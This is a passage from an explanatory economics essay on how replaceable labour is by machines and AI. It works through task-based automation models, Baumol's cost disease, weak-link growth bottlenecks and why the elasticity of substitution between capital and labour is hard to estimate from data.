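The fall in the wage also assumes that nobody builds more machines. Moving the boundary from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the rental price of capital from 0.27 to 1, which gives people a strong reason to invest. If they keep investing until the rental price returns to 0.27, the capital stock reaches 2.87 and the wage 2.20, about 50% higher than before the invention. With σ below one, the extra capital also raises labour's share, but only to 74%, which reverses part of the displacement. So capital can accumulate while labour's share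 falls even though σ is below one. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that Piketty may have had the order of events wrong, and that automation both lowered labour's share and attracted capital. Anyone who assumed that technology had not changed would infer a σ above one from the same figures.

### Substitution inside tasks and between them

The within-task elasticity measures how easily capital replaces labour inside a single task, and it comes closest to what people usually mean when they call a worker replaceable. In the Acemoglu and Restrepo model, it is infinite in automated tasks and zero in the rest. The economy-wide elasticity does not reflect it, though, because nobody works on the automated tasks any more.

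Real tasks usually involve both people and equipment. If the within-task elasticity is the same everywhere, the elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average:

aggregate elasticity = (1 − χ) × within-task elasticity + χ × cross-task elasticity

The weight χ (chi) lies between zero and one and measures how much tasks differ in their reliance on capital. If every task uses the same mix of capital and labour, a rise in wages increases the cost of all tasks by the same proportion, so firms have no reason to shift between tasks and χ is zero. If each task uses only capital or only labour, there is no mix to adjust within a task and χ is one.

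Suppose an economy has two tasks that cost the same in total. Capital accounts for 20% of the cost of one and 80% of the cost of the other, which makes χ 0.36. If the within-task elasticity is 2 and the cross-task elasticity is 0.5, the aggregate elasticity is 1.46. Now suppose new technology divides the work more sharply, so that capital accounts for 5% of the cost of one task and 95% of the other. χ rises to 0.81 and the aggregate elasticity falls below one, to 0.79, even though the within-task and cross-task elasticities haven't changed. A measured economy-wide σ can therefore rise or fall because of a change in how work is divided between people and machines. Accordingly, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2026) work from micro elasticities up to macro ones in *Tasks at Work*.

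### New tasks and better machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the rough stability of labour's share by the arrival of new tasks, in which people have an advantage over machines. Software testing and radiography are plausible examples. If the boundary moved only one way, labour's share would have been falling for two centuries. In the model, each new task enters at the top of the range and an old one drops out at the bottom. Starting from I = 0.5, enough new tasks to renew a fifth of the range would leave machines doing 30% of the work again, and labour's share would return to 84%. If people and machines were equally good at everything, output would also fall back to 1.72, so firms would not adopt the new tasks. They adopt them only where people are better at the new work than machines were at the work it replaces.

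In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared lists of American job titles across decades and estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

Machines can also improve at the tasks they already do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the deepening of automation. If the machines in the starting economy become twice as productive while still doing 30% of the tasks, output rises from 1.72 to 1.87, the wage from 1.46 to 1.71 and labour's share from 84% to 92%. This has the same effect as a rise in capital's efficiency term, A_K, which favours labour when σ is below one.

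Better machines and wider automation thus pull labour's share in opposite directions when σ is below one. Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, built a theory of growth on this contest. In the simplified model used here, if investment holds the rental price of a machine at r and each machine produces Z units of a task, the outcome is:

labour's share = 1 − I × (r/Z)^(1−σ)

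With σ at 0.5, a 10% improvement in machines leaves labour's share at 84% only if the boundary also moves, from 0.300 to 0.315. Labour's share falls if the boundary moves further and rises if it moves less. Jones and Liu use this balance to explain how income shares can stay steady even though much of technical progress comes from better machines, which a plain CES function with σ below one cannot explain. On this account, a falling labour share means that automation has been outpacing improvements in machines, and σ has nothing to do with the change. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) carry out a preliminary accounting exercise for key American sectors. They find that better machines contributed most of past productivity growth, and that the main benefit of automating a task was to move it to something that improves quickly.

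### Evidence from pay and employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo published the most direct test in 2022, in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and country of birth, and followed each group's pay from 1980 to 2016. For each group they estimated "task displacement", the proportion of its work that automation had taken. This was high for groups whose members had worked mostly in routine jobs in industries where labour's share of income later fell. Differences in task displacement accounted for 50% to 70% of the change in relative wages among the groups. The result held when they allowed for weaker unions, firms' market power and investment unrelated to automation. Their simulation of the whole economy implied that automation had reduced the real pay of men without a high school diploma by 8.8%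 while raising productivity only modestly, as one would expect of so-so technologies.

Using industries' labour shares to detect automation is the weak point, because cheaper capital would also lower them if σ were above one. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the fall in labour shares that they could link to robots, specialised machinery and specialised software. That version is more persuasive, and it gave similar results.

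*Robots and Jobs* (2020), their study of robots, compares local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 rather than using labour shares. It measures each area's exposure by the robots its industries had been adopting. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The areas most exposed to robots had not followed different trends before 1990. Because the method compares areas, it cannot show whether the country as a whole gained, for instance from cheaper goods.

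There is only an indirect estimate of the balance between displacement and new tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that from 1947 to 1987 displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017 the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%. They took the changes in each industry's labour share and subtracted what prices would explain if σ were 0.8. So even under the task account, estimating how much automation there has been requires a value of σ.

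Restrepo (2024), in *Automation*, reviewed the wider literature and found broad qualitative support for task models and for displacement. Many studies find that workers fare worse where machines take over their tasks, but far fewer can estimate how large the productivity effect was.

The task model also makes a prediction about AI that a single σ between AI and labour does not. A worker whose job consists of many tasks can move effort to the ones AI does not do. So for a given average exposure to AI, demand for a job should be higher if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks than if it is spread over all of them. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025) by measuring how closely the tasks of workers in different firms matched the AI applications in use between 2010 and 2023. Demand fell where average exposure was high but,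 for a given average, rose where exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Total employment changed little, because firms that used AI became more productive and hired more people overall. Nearly all of this evidence predates widespread use of large language models.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed later evidence. On online freelancing platforms, demand for skills that AI could easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50%, while demand for AI-related work grew. American companies that adopted AI cut hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%. In Denmark the effects were smaller than 1%. The freelancing results fit the task account well, because the losses are concentrated where machines became able to do the whole job. They would also fit a high σ between AI and translators, since AI translation became very cheap at the same time. The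 Danish result is a reminder that what a machine can do and what employers actually hand over to it may differ for years. All these studies describe weaker systems than those of 2026.

### When prices move the boundary

The argument so far assumes that technology alone sets the boundary between the tasks machines do and the tasks people do. Defenders of σ reply that firms choose what to automate, and that wages influence the choice. The Acemoglu and Restrepo model allows for this. If a machine can do a task but costs more than the people who do it now, firms keep the people, so they automate fewer tasks than the technology allows. A rise in wages then leads them to automate more tasks as well as shift between tasks.

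Letting firms choose which tasks to automate can raise the elasticity greatly. Suppose that in the example economy there were no technical limit on automation, and people and machines were equally good at every task. Firms would automate until a unit of capital cost the same as a unit of labour, and total output would be K + L. Capital and labour would be perfect substitutes for the economy as a whole, although the cross-task elasticity was still 0.5. More realistically, people keep the tasks they do comparatively well. Suppose the cross-task elasticity is one, machines do half the tasks, and labour's advantage over machines grows by 4% with each further hundredth of the range of tasks. If the boundary between automated and other tasks is fixed, a 1% rise in relative wages raises the capital-labour ratio by 1%. If firms can also move the boundary, the ratio rises by 2%. An elasticity measured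 over a period long enough for firms to move the boundary therefore includes replacement, and it is higher where machines are nearly as good as people at the next tasks to be automated.

Hicks counted the search for new methods prompted by expensive labour as part of substitution. *Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu, 2024) extends this idea to inventors and notes a parallel with Paul Samuelson's LeChatelier principle, under which demand responds more to prices in the long run because more things have time to adjust. In Acemoglu's model, one set of companies develops technology and another employs people. When capital becomes more plentiful, technology that uses it becomes more profitable to develop, so automation increases.

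In Acemoglu's simplest example, output is (1−θ)L + θK, where θ is the extent of automation and the wage equals 1−θ. If there is one unit of labour and developing automation costs 5θ², companies choose θ = 0.3 when the economy has four units of capital and θ = 0.5 when it has six. The extra capital lowers the wage from 0.7 to 0.5. Hicks's rule that more capital raises the income of other inputs fails here because technology is no longer fixed. In a CES version, more capital also lowers the wage whenever σ is above some threshold. The result depends on the firms that choose the technology being different from those that choose the workforce. If each firm chose both, without affecting the others, more capital could not lower wages. In Acemoglu's full growth model, wages rise over the longer run, but an increase in saving lowers them at first and can slow their growth afterwards.

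This is awkward for both defenders and critics of σ. In the example, the capital-labour ratio rises by half, but labour becomes cheaper relative to capital. Dividing the first change by the second gives a negative elasticity, which no isoquant can have. Once invention responds strongly enough to the supply of capital, the long-run relation between quantities and prices still includes the effect of machines replacing labour, but it is no longer an elasticity of substitution in the CES sense.

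There is evidence that employers and inventors respond in this way. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with the fastest-ageing workforces, and therefore a shortage of middle-aged production workers, adopted more industrial robots. But the response takes time. In *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026), Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues point out that firms have to reorganise their work before they profit from AI, so income shares in the meantime understate how far cheaper AI will eventually replace labour. An estimate from a few years of data is therefore closer to the elasticity with a fixed boundary, and only one from decades of data is likely to include much of the choice about what to automate.

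Even a long-run elasticity estimated from decades of data would miss some automation. It captures the automation that wages bring about, such as robots in a country short of welders. But large language models grew out of general research on predicting text, and no rise in translators' pay prompted their ability to translate. When machines take over a task for reasons unrelated to wages, people lose it at unchanged prices, and an elasticity does not measure the change because it compares quantities at different prices.

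## The view that some human work remains a bottleneck

Machines can take over most tasks and still leave labour scarce if producers cannot do without the tasks that remain. A restaurant with free robot cooks still needs people to serve and wash up, and because the food costs less to make, it can afford to pay them more. Economists who take this view expect cheap machines to raise the value of work that only people can do.

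### Baumol's cost disease

The American economist William Baumol supplied the original mechanism in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it can rise only now and then. Buyers of manufactured goods such as air conditioners do not care how many hours of labour went into them, but in teaching or live music the labour is much of what the customer pays for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and an audience would object to using fewer players.

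Suppose output per hour grows by 2% a year in factories and not at all in concert halls, and both pay the same wage because workers can move between them. If wages keep pace with factory productivity, the cost of a factory good stays constant, but the cost of a concert doubles every 35 years. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

The outcome depends on how buyers respond as the price of concerts rises. If they give up concerts, live music shrinks into a luxury, as Baumol thought had happened to stately homes and made-to-measure clothes. If they keep buying concerts and factory goods in the same proportions, workers have to move from factories to concert halls. Starting from an equal split, 88% of workers are in concert halls after a century, and the economy's growth rate has fallen from 1% a year to about 0.24%. Baumol allowed that his division was a matter of degree, since broadcasting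 and recording had greatly raised musicians' productivity for listeners willing to accept them in place of a concert.

Nordhaus restated the mechanism with two goods, information and handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, handicrafts eventually take nearly all spending, and growth falls to the rate at which handicraft productivity improves. If it is above one, spending moves to information and growth speeds up, which he called "cost euphoria". The same logic applies to inputs in production. He concluded that if substitution is inelastic, rapid improvements in information technology will "eventually be irrelevant to the economy". His test on American spending, described earlier, found a slight movement in Baumol's direction.

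### When machines do almost everything

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones combined Baumol's mechanism with the task model of the previous section, setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one.

An extreme case shows how this works. Suppose machines do a share I of all tasks at no cost, and the cross-task elasticity is 0.5. The task formula then becomes:

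Y = 1 ÷ ∫ (1/y(i)) di

Each task adds 1/y(i) to the integral, so scarce tasks add a lot and abundant ones add little. Automated tasks, which firms can have in unlimited quantity, add nothing. The L workers spread themselves over the remaining 1−I of the tasks, so each of those gets L/(1−I) of labour, and the integral equals (1−I)²/L. Output is therefore:

Y = L ÷ (1−I)²

For other values of the cross-task elasticity σ, the exponent is 1/(1−σ) instead of 2. These are the results as multiples of output without machines:

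| Share of tasks machines do | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 720 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

With σ at 0.5 and machines doing 90% of tasks, output is 100 times higher. One factor of ten comes from workers putting ten times as much labour into each remaining task, and the other comes from nine tenths of the tasks no longer limiting output. Since the machines are free, workers receive all the income, and the average wage also rises a hundredfold.

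The tasks left to humans always limit output, but the limit rises as more tasks are automated. Automating another 1% of all tasks raises output by 2% when machines do nothing yet, and by 23% when they already do 90%. *Beware arguments from cost disease* (Coey, 2025) makes the related point that cost disease can cause growth to stagnate after AI has transformed large parts of the economy and made people much richer. In Nordhaus's conclusion, "irrelevant" refers to further improvements in the same machines, and the gains already made remain.

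The cost of real machines reduces both labour's share of income and the wage. If a unit of machine work costs a hundredth of a unit of output, labour receives 91% of income at I = 0.9 and the wage is 83 times its original level. If it costs a quarter of a unit, labour receives 55% and the wage is 30 times its original level.

A more serious difficulty is that the calculation assumes that every worker can move into the remaining tasks. If nobody could move, output would rise tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The tenth of workers already in those tasks would each earn a hundred times as much, and the other nine tenths would earn nothing. So a bottleneck protects labour's share of income, but it protects most workers only if they can do the remaining work.

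Jones and Tonetti use the version without movement to estimate how much AI could soon add to GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited productivity in software would raise GDP by about 2% if the cross-task elasticity is 0.5. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 20% at 0.3.

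Such estimates depend heavily on the elasticity. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes a calculation in which Barnett classified 34% of tasks as possible to do remotely and asked what would happen if the remote workforce grew a thousandfold. Output rises 1.5 to 3 times with an elasticity of 0.5, but 300 times with an elasticity of 10. He based the elasticity of 10 on the shift to remote work during the Covid pandemic, which showed how well people could do a given task from home instead of in the office. That is poor evidence on whether more accounting can make up for a shortage of nurses, so 10 is probably far too high for this calculation.

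### Signs of a bottleneck in past data

If this view is right, an input that improves quickly should receive a shrinking share of income. In the model that Aghion and colleagues built, with the elasticity at 0.5 and the simplifications of the previous section:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = (I ÷ (1−I))² ÷ (K/L)

Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while accumulating more capital lowers it. If machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing 60%, capital per worker has to rise 2.25 times to keep the shares unchanged. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the effect of accumulating capital also explains why agriculture's share of GDP has fallen toward zero in rich countries. Farming became so productive that its prices fell faster than its sales rose. But people also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, whatever its price, so falling prices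 explain only part of the decline.

In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share rises from zero to about a third and stays there, even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. Growth is steady because, under the free-machine formula, output grows by about 2% a year for as long as the human share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year. The result requires automation to be slow relative to investment. If automation is fast enough, capital's share goes to 100%.

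Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. This is good evidence that computing and the rest of production are gross complements. But the rest of production includes buildings and other machinery as well as people, so the falling share does not show that labour in particular was the scarce input.

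To measure automation, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines had taken over in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. They then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating tasks in 1950 but machines and people had improved as fast as they really did. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) would have disappeared. Capital's share would have fallen to almost nothing, because the improving machines would still have done only a third of the tasks.

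That estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. In the main calculation, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points and the case for a large loss of growth no longer holds. The result also depends on the cross-task elasticity. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is at least 57%.

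The view also predicts that the measured elasticity between capital and labour will stay below one even as machines take over many tasks, because automation changes only the weights in the formula. Estimates can also reflect firms' choices about what to automate, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. Most estimates are below one, and Bontadini and colleagues read their 2026 results as consistent with weak links.

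However, a low elasticity cannot show how far away the limit is. In the free-machine example, the elasticity is 0.5 whether machines do half of the tasks or 99% of them, but output is 2,500 times higher at 99%.

### How long the bottleneck could last

Jones and Tonetti also simulated a future in which machines gradually take over the tasks that produce goods and new ideas. More ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

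In one simulation, machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. One version of the simulation permanently reserves 3% of tasks for people, another has human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and a third reaches full automation at a definite date. The three paths look the same for the next 75 years. After that, growth falls toward 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks stay human, and explodes if none do.

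In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of this feedback. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for it:

feedback = (growth of workers' own productivity + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ growth of total output

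The automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, estimated at 1.7% for private business since 1950. If σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks, is 0.3, the feedback is approximately (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) ÷ 3, or just under one, and growth eventually settles at a steady rate. If σ is 0.5, the same approximation gives 1.3, and growth explodes because the feedback is above one. The forecast of steady growth therefore depends on σ being at the low end of its plausible range, as well as on slow automation.

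*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI developers largely to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks. The pace of automation matters at least as much. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will arrive earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. In the free-machine formula with σ at 0.3, growth of 30% requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. A low elasticity does not rule out such a large increase.

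Much also depends on which tasks are left. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergartens and playing professional sport for at least several decades. Wiring is on the list because it is hard for robots, so better robots could take it over, but they won't replace athletes, because spectators want to watch people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. People are no longer the only ones who choose what to investigate, so the example explains the mechanism better than it predicts which tasks will stay with people.

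The scarce input may not be human labour. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while the efficiency of power plants has improved modestly and faces physical limits. If energy were the last bottleneck, income would go to its owners, as with the fixed resources that Trammell and Korinek considered. The theory implies that something essential and hard to improve will become expensive, but not that it will be human labour.

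### A sector that needs few workers

The strongest reply is that an economy may be able to grow without automating its bottleneck. A sector that needs almost no labour could expand until it made up most of the economy, which would raise the aggregate elasticity even if no firm changed its methods.

Something similar seems to have happened to land. Before 1600, British wages rose only when the population fell, because land was limited. A growth model that Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson fitted to centuries of British data suggests that land then became much less important. From about 1750, population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly. If production had still depended on land as before, rents would have risen sharply, but they stayed nearly flat. The timing fits the spread of steam power. Growing firewood and fodder for horses takes a great deal of land, while mining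 coal takes very little, so industries that ran on coal could expand without using much more land.

The history of farmland fits poorly with the bottleneck view. Land remained essential because people still needed food, so the weak-link argument implies that farmland owners should have received a growing share of income. Instead, their income stayed roughly the same while everyone else became richer. The parallel with labour is imperfect, because higher yields and imported food made land less scarce, whereas the world as a whole cannot import labour. Labour also has far more varied uses than land did.

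The weighted average from the previous section shows when the reply works. Suppose capital accounts for 20% of costs in the ordinary sector and 95% in a low-labour sector. Suppose also that the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.5 within each sector, and the elasticity between the two sectors' products is 3. When the low-labour sector receives 5% of spending, the aggregate elasticity is 0.87. If the relative price of its products then falls by 77%, its share of spending rises to half, and the aggregate elasticity rises to 1.94.

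If the elasticity between the two sectors' products is 0.5 instead, the same fall in price cuts the low-labour sector's share of spending from 5% to about 2.5%, and the aggregate elasticity stays at 0.5. The sector sells more but earns a smaller share of total income, as agriculture did. This did not happen to coal, because heat from coal does the same job as heat from wood. The reply therefore depends on whether buyers will accept what AI and robots produce in place of what people produce, as listeners accepted recordings in place of some concerts.

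Investment offers a partial way round this condition. Trammell and Korinek showed that robots that build robots can sustain rapid growth in the production of capital goods while consumer goods still need workers. Growth without labour requires labour's share of revenue to be low across the whole supply chain, so the sector's own payroll is a poor guide to whether it has reached that point. If an AI company pays 10% of its revenue to its staff and 60% to suppliers of chips, buildings and electricity, and half of the suppliers' revenue goes to workers, labour still receives 40% of the company's revenue.

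Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove the bottleneck in any case. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks robots could plausibly make it easy to substitute capital for labour. He expects capital's share to rise, but thinks it could stop at 60% or 70%. For the share to approach 100%, either people must have no comparative advantage in any task, or the return on capital must stay above depreciation plus the 3–5% that savers require, however much capital there is. Adding capital pushes the return down because buyers will value the trillionth chip less than the first.

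Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return that investors need. This second point is weaker, because obsolescence only delays the replacement of workers by a few years. If the price of the $100,000 machine in the first section fell by 30% a year instead of 3%, using it for a year would cost $45,000 instead of $18,000. But after three years a new machine would cost about $34,000, and using it for a year would cost about $15,000.

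## Whether the data can tell easy substitution from automation

Forecasts of how replaceable labour will become depend heavily on σ, which economists have to infer from past prices and quantities. The inference can be fragile. Nordhaus's estimates for American business after 1965, for example, were above or below one depending on what he assumed about technical change.

### The basic regression

The usual method starts from the rule that a cost-minimising firm with a CES production function chooses a capital-labour ratio proportional to (w/r)^σ. In logarithms, the rule is a straight line:

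ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

An economist plots each year as a point, with ln(w/r) on the horizontal axis and ln(K/L) on the vertical axis, and uses regression to find the line that fits the points best. The slope of that line is the estimate of σ. If wages rose by 50% relative to the rental price of capital over thirty years and the capital-labour ratio rose by 25%, the slope would be about 0.55.

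A second version uses income shares:

ln(wL/rK) = constant + (1 − σ) × ln(w/r)

In the same example, labour's income rises by 20% relative to capital's, so the slope is 0.45 and σ is again 0.55. If income shares stay the same while wages rise, the slope is zero and σ is one.

National accounts do not list w or r, so economists have to construct them. Antràs (2004), in *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?*, studied the American private sector from 1948 to 1998. He calculated the wage by adding employees' total pay, including their employers' social insurance contributions, to two thirds of the income of the self-employed, then dividing by the amount of labour. He measured labour both as the number of people at work and as an index of 168 categories of worker, weighted by their pay. He calculated the rental price by dividing the sum of corporate profits, net interest and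 rental income by the capital stock. Other economists calculate it from interest rates, wear and changes in the price of machines, as in the $100,000 machine example.

### The impossibility theorem

The straight line leaves out technical change. With the efficiency terms A_K and A_L in the production function, the rule becomes:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(A_L/A_K)

Nobody can observe the last term, the bias of technical change. If it moves with wages, the slope of the fitted line combines the effects of both.

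Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products cannot, by themselves, separate the elasticity of substitution from biased technical change.

Each year's data give one point on that year's isoquant and, from the price ratio, the slope at that point. σ describes how the slope changes along an isoquant, so measuring it takes at least two points on the same curve. By the following year, technology may have moved the curve, and we cannot tell from the data whether it has.

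For the CES function, the proof takes only a few lines. Let s_K and s_L be the income shares of capital and labour. Choose any value of σ except one, and calculate for every year:

A_K = (Y/K) × (s_K/α)^(σ/(σ−1))

A_L = (Y/L) × (s_L/(1−α))^(σ/(σ−1))

Putting these two series, A_K and A_L, back into the production function reproduces output, the wage and the rental price exactly. A σ of 0.5 and a σ of 2 can therefore both fit every figure perfectly, with different histories of technology. A longer record does not help, because each extra year adds two facts, output and capital's share of income, and two unknowns, A_K and A_L. When σ is exactly one, changes in efficiency cannot alter income shares, but changes in the weight α can, so this case fits the data equally well.

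Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare telling easy substitution from automation to estimating a demand curve. If the price of coffee and the amount sold both change, either buyers or growers may be responsible, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which. Estimating σ likewise requires either an assumption that limits how technology can change or a change in prices that technology did not cause.

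### A wrong answer from correct data

In the task economy used earlier, the cross-task elasticity is 0.5, machines do 30% of tasks, and there is one unit each of capital and labour. An hour of labour then costs 5.44 times as much as an hour of capital. Suppose that machines take over another fifth of all tasks, so that I rises from 0.3 to 0.5, while people build enough machines to triple the capital-labour ratio. The price ratio in this economy is:

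w/r = ((1 − I)/I × K/L)²

The wage relative to the rental price of capital rises by 65%, to 9, while the capital-labour ratio triples. An economist who ignored automation would divide ln 3 by ln 1.65 and conclude that σ was about 2.2, although it was 0.5 throughout. Data for the years in between might not reveal the mistake. If the capital-labour ratio and the ratio of automated to other tasks both grew at steady rates, every point would lie exactly on the line with a slope of 2.2.

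With the true σ, the rise in relative wages would have increased the capital-labour ratio by only 29%. The transfer of tasks to machines accounts for the rest, and other values of σ divide the same tripling differently:

| Assumed σ | Capital-labour ratio multiplied by, because of prices | Multiplied by, because of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.81 |
| 1.5 | 2.13 | 1.41 |
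| 2.19 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4.52 | 0.66 |

Output data do not rule out any of these rows. Output in the example rises from 1.72 to 3. With σ at 2.19, the extra capital would raise it only to 2.15, but a 40% neutral improvement in productivity would account for the rest of the increase.

Although 2.2 is the wrong value for σ, it still contains information about replacement. If machines had taken over fewer tasks while the capital-labour ratio tripled, the regression would have given a lower figure:

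| Share of tasks machines do at the end | w/r at the end | Labour's share of income | Estimate of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no automation) | 49 | 94% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 20.3 | 87% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 9 | 75% | 2.2 |
| 55% | 6.0 | 67% | 10.8 |
| 60% | 4 | 57% | −3.6 |

Automation alone pushes the estimate above one when machines do about 43% of the tasks. The estimate is not σ, and it is also a poor gauge of how much machines have replaced people. It rises steeply as automation brings the growth of relative wages to a halt, and turns negative once relative wages fall. It also responds to other kinds of progress. If the division of tasks stayed the same but machines became twice as productive at theirs, the estimate would drop from 0.5 to 0.38.

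### Assuming a steady bias

The simplest restriction is that technical change is neutral, so that A_L/A_K never changes. Antràs showed why this assumption nearly always gives a σ close to one for the United States. Between 1948 and 1998 the capital-labour ratio rose steadily while income shares stayed roughly constant. If technical change was neutral, only a σ of one fits both facts. Using his best data, he estimated the relation in six forms and got values between 1.00 and 1.02. These estimates are not strong evidence for the Cobb-Douglas function, because they result from assuming neutrality.

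Antràs then allowed the efficiency of labour and of capital each to grow at its own constant rate. This adds to the regression a time trend, which rises by the same amount every year and represents the bias. The estimates of the elasticity fell to between 0.55 and 0.95.

Including a time trend makes σ hard to estimate when the economy grows steadily. Suppose the capital-labour ratio and relative wages both rise by 2% a year, and labour's efficiency also rises by 2% a year relative to capital's. The equation then becomes 2 = σ × 2 + (1 − σ) × 2, which is true for every σ. The long-run movements therefore can't identify σ, and the estimate depends on years in which wages and the capital-labour ratio departed from their trends.

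Automation that arrives in bursts distorts the data from exactly those years. Suppose that in the task economy machines quickly go from doing 30% of tasks to doing 40%, before anyone can create new tasks. Relative wages fall from 5.44 to 2.25 while the capital-labour ratio stays at one, and this change in prices without a change in quantities pulls the estimate of σ toward zero. Unmeasured automation therefore raises the estimate when it accompanies a long rise in relative wages, as in the example that gave 2.2, but can lower it when a trend has absorbed that rise.

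Grossman and Oberfield object more generally that the time trend "simply assumes" the problem away. Economists cannot test an assumption about the bias of technical change without knowing σ, which is what they are trying to find.

Antràs estimated that the efficiency of labour rose by about 1.9% a year while that of capital fell by 1.3% to 1.6% a year, which hints that a simple story of improving efficiency is incomplete. He suggests that his price index captured improvements in equipment better than his labour index captured improvements in workers. Automation would also produce this pattern. With σ at 0.5, raising the share of tasks done by machines from 30% to 50% has the same effect on the CES formula as a 64% fall in the efficiency of machines and a 96% rise in that of workers. The machines in the example are as good as before but are spread over more tasks, which a formula with fixed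 weights can represent only as a loss of efficiency.

### Estimating several equations together

In a competitive economy, the same σ should fit three relations: how output depends on inputs, how the wage depends on output per worker, and how the rental price depends on output per unit of capital. Antràs estimated the two price relations separately and, with a time trend included, found a σ of 0.91 from the wage and 0.55 from the rental price. Estimating the equations as one system requires one value of σ to fit all three.

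Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, estimated a normalised three-equation system, using averages over 1953 to 1998 as the baseline. They let the data determine whether the growth rate of each efficiency term stayed constant or faded over time, rather than assuming it was constant. They estimated σ at between 0.5 and 0.7, and found that labour's efficiency grew at a nearly constant rate while the growth of capital's efficiency faded.

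The production function helps because it is curved. Near the baseline, it is approximately:

ln(output per worker) = straight-line terms + [(σ − 1)/(2σ)] × π₀(1 − π₀) × x²

Here π₀ is capital's baseline share of income, and x is the log change in effective capital per unit of effective labour since the baseline. The last term disappears when σ is one, so a bend in the output series is evidence that σ differs from one. The bend is small when income shares have moved little, because x drives both. With σ at 0.5, a change in x large enough to cut labour's share from 67% to 62% bends output by only about 0.5%, and a recession can easily push output further from its trend than that. Klump and colleagues acknowledge that σ is easier to identify when income shares and the ratio of capital to output drift over time.

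Simulations can test a method because the researcher knows the true answer. In *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*, McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma generated artificial economies and estimated σ from them. They found that systems of equations did better than single equations, especially with normalisation, and presented this as a challenge to the received view that σ and the bias of technical change cannot be identified together. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, cite the same work for a more pessimistic conclusion, that the true elasticity is difficult to recover even when technical change has the assumed form.

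The same team later examined what happens when the assumption is wrong. Léon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012), in *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation*, simulated 50 years of data 5,000 times for each of several kinds of technical change. They then estimated σ while requiring progress to be neutral, to improve only labour or to improve only capital. When the requirement matched the simulated technology, the typical estimate was very close to the truth. Across all the combinations, including the mismatched ones, the median estimates had these ranges:

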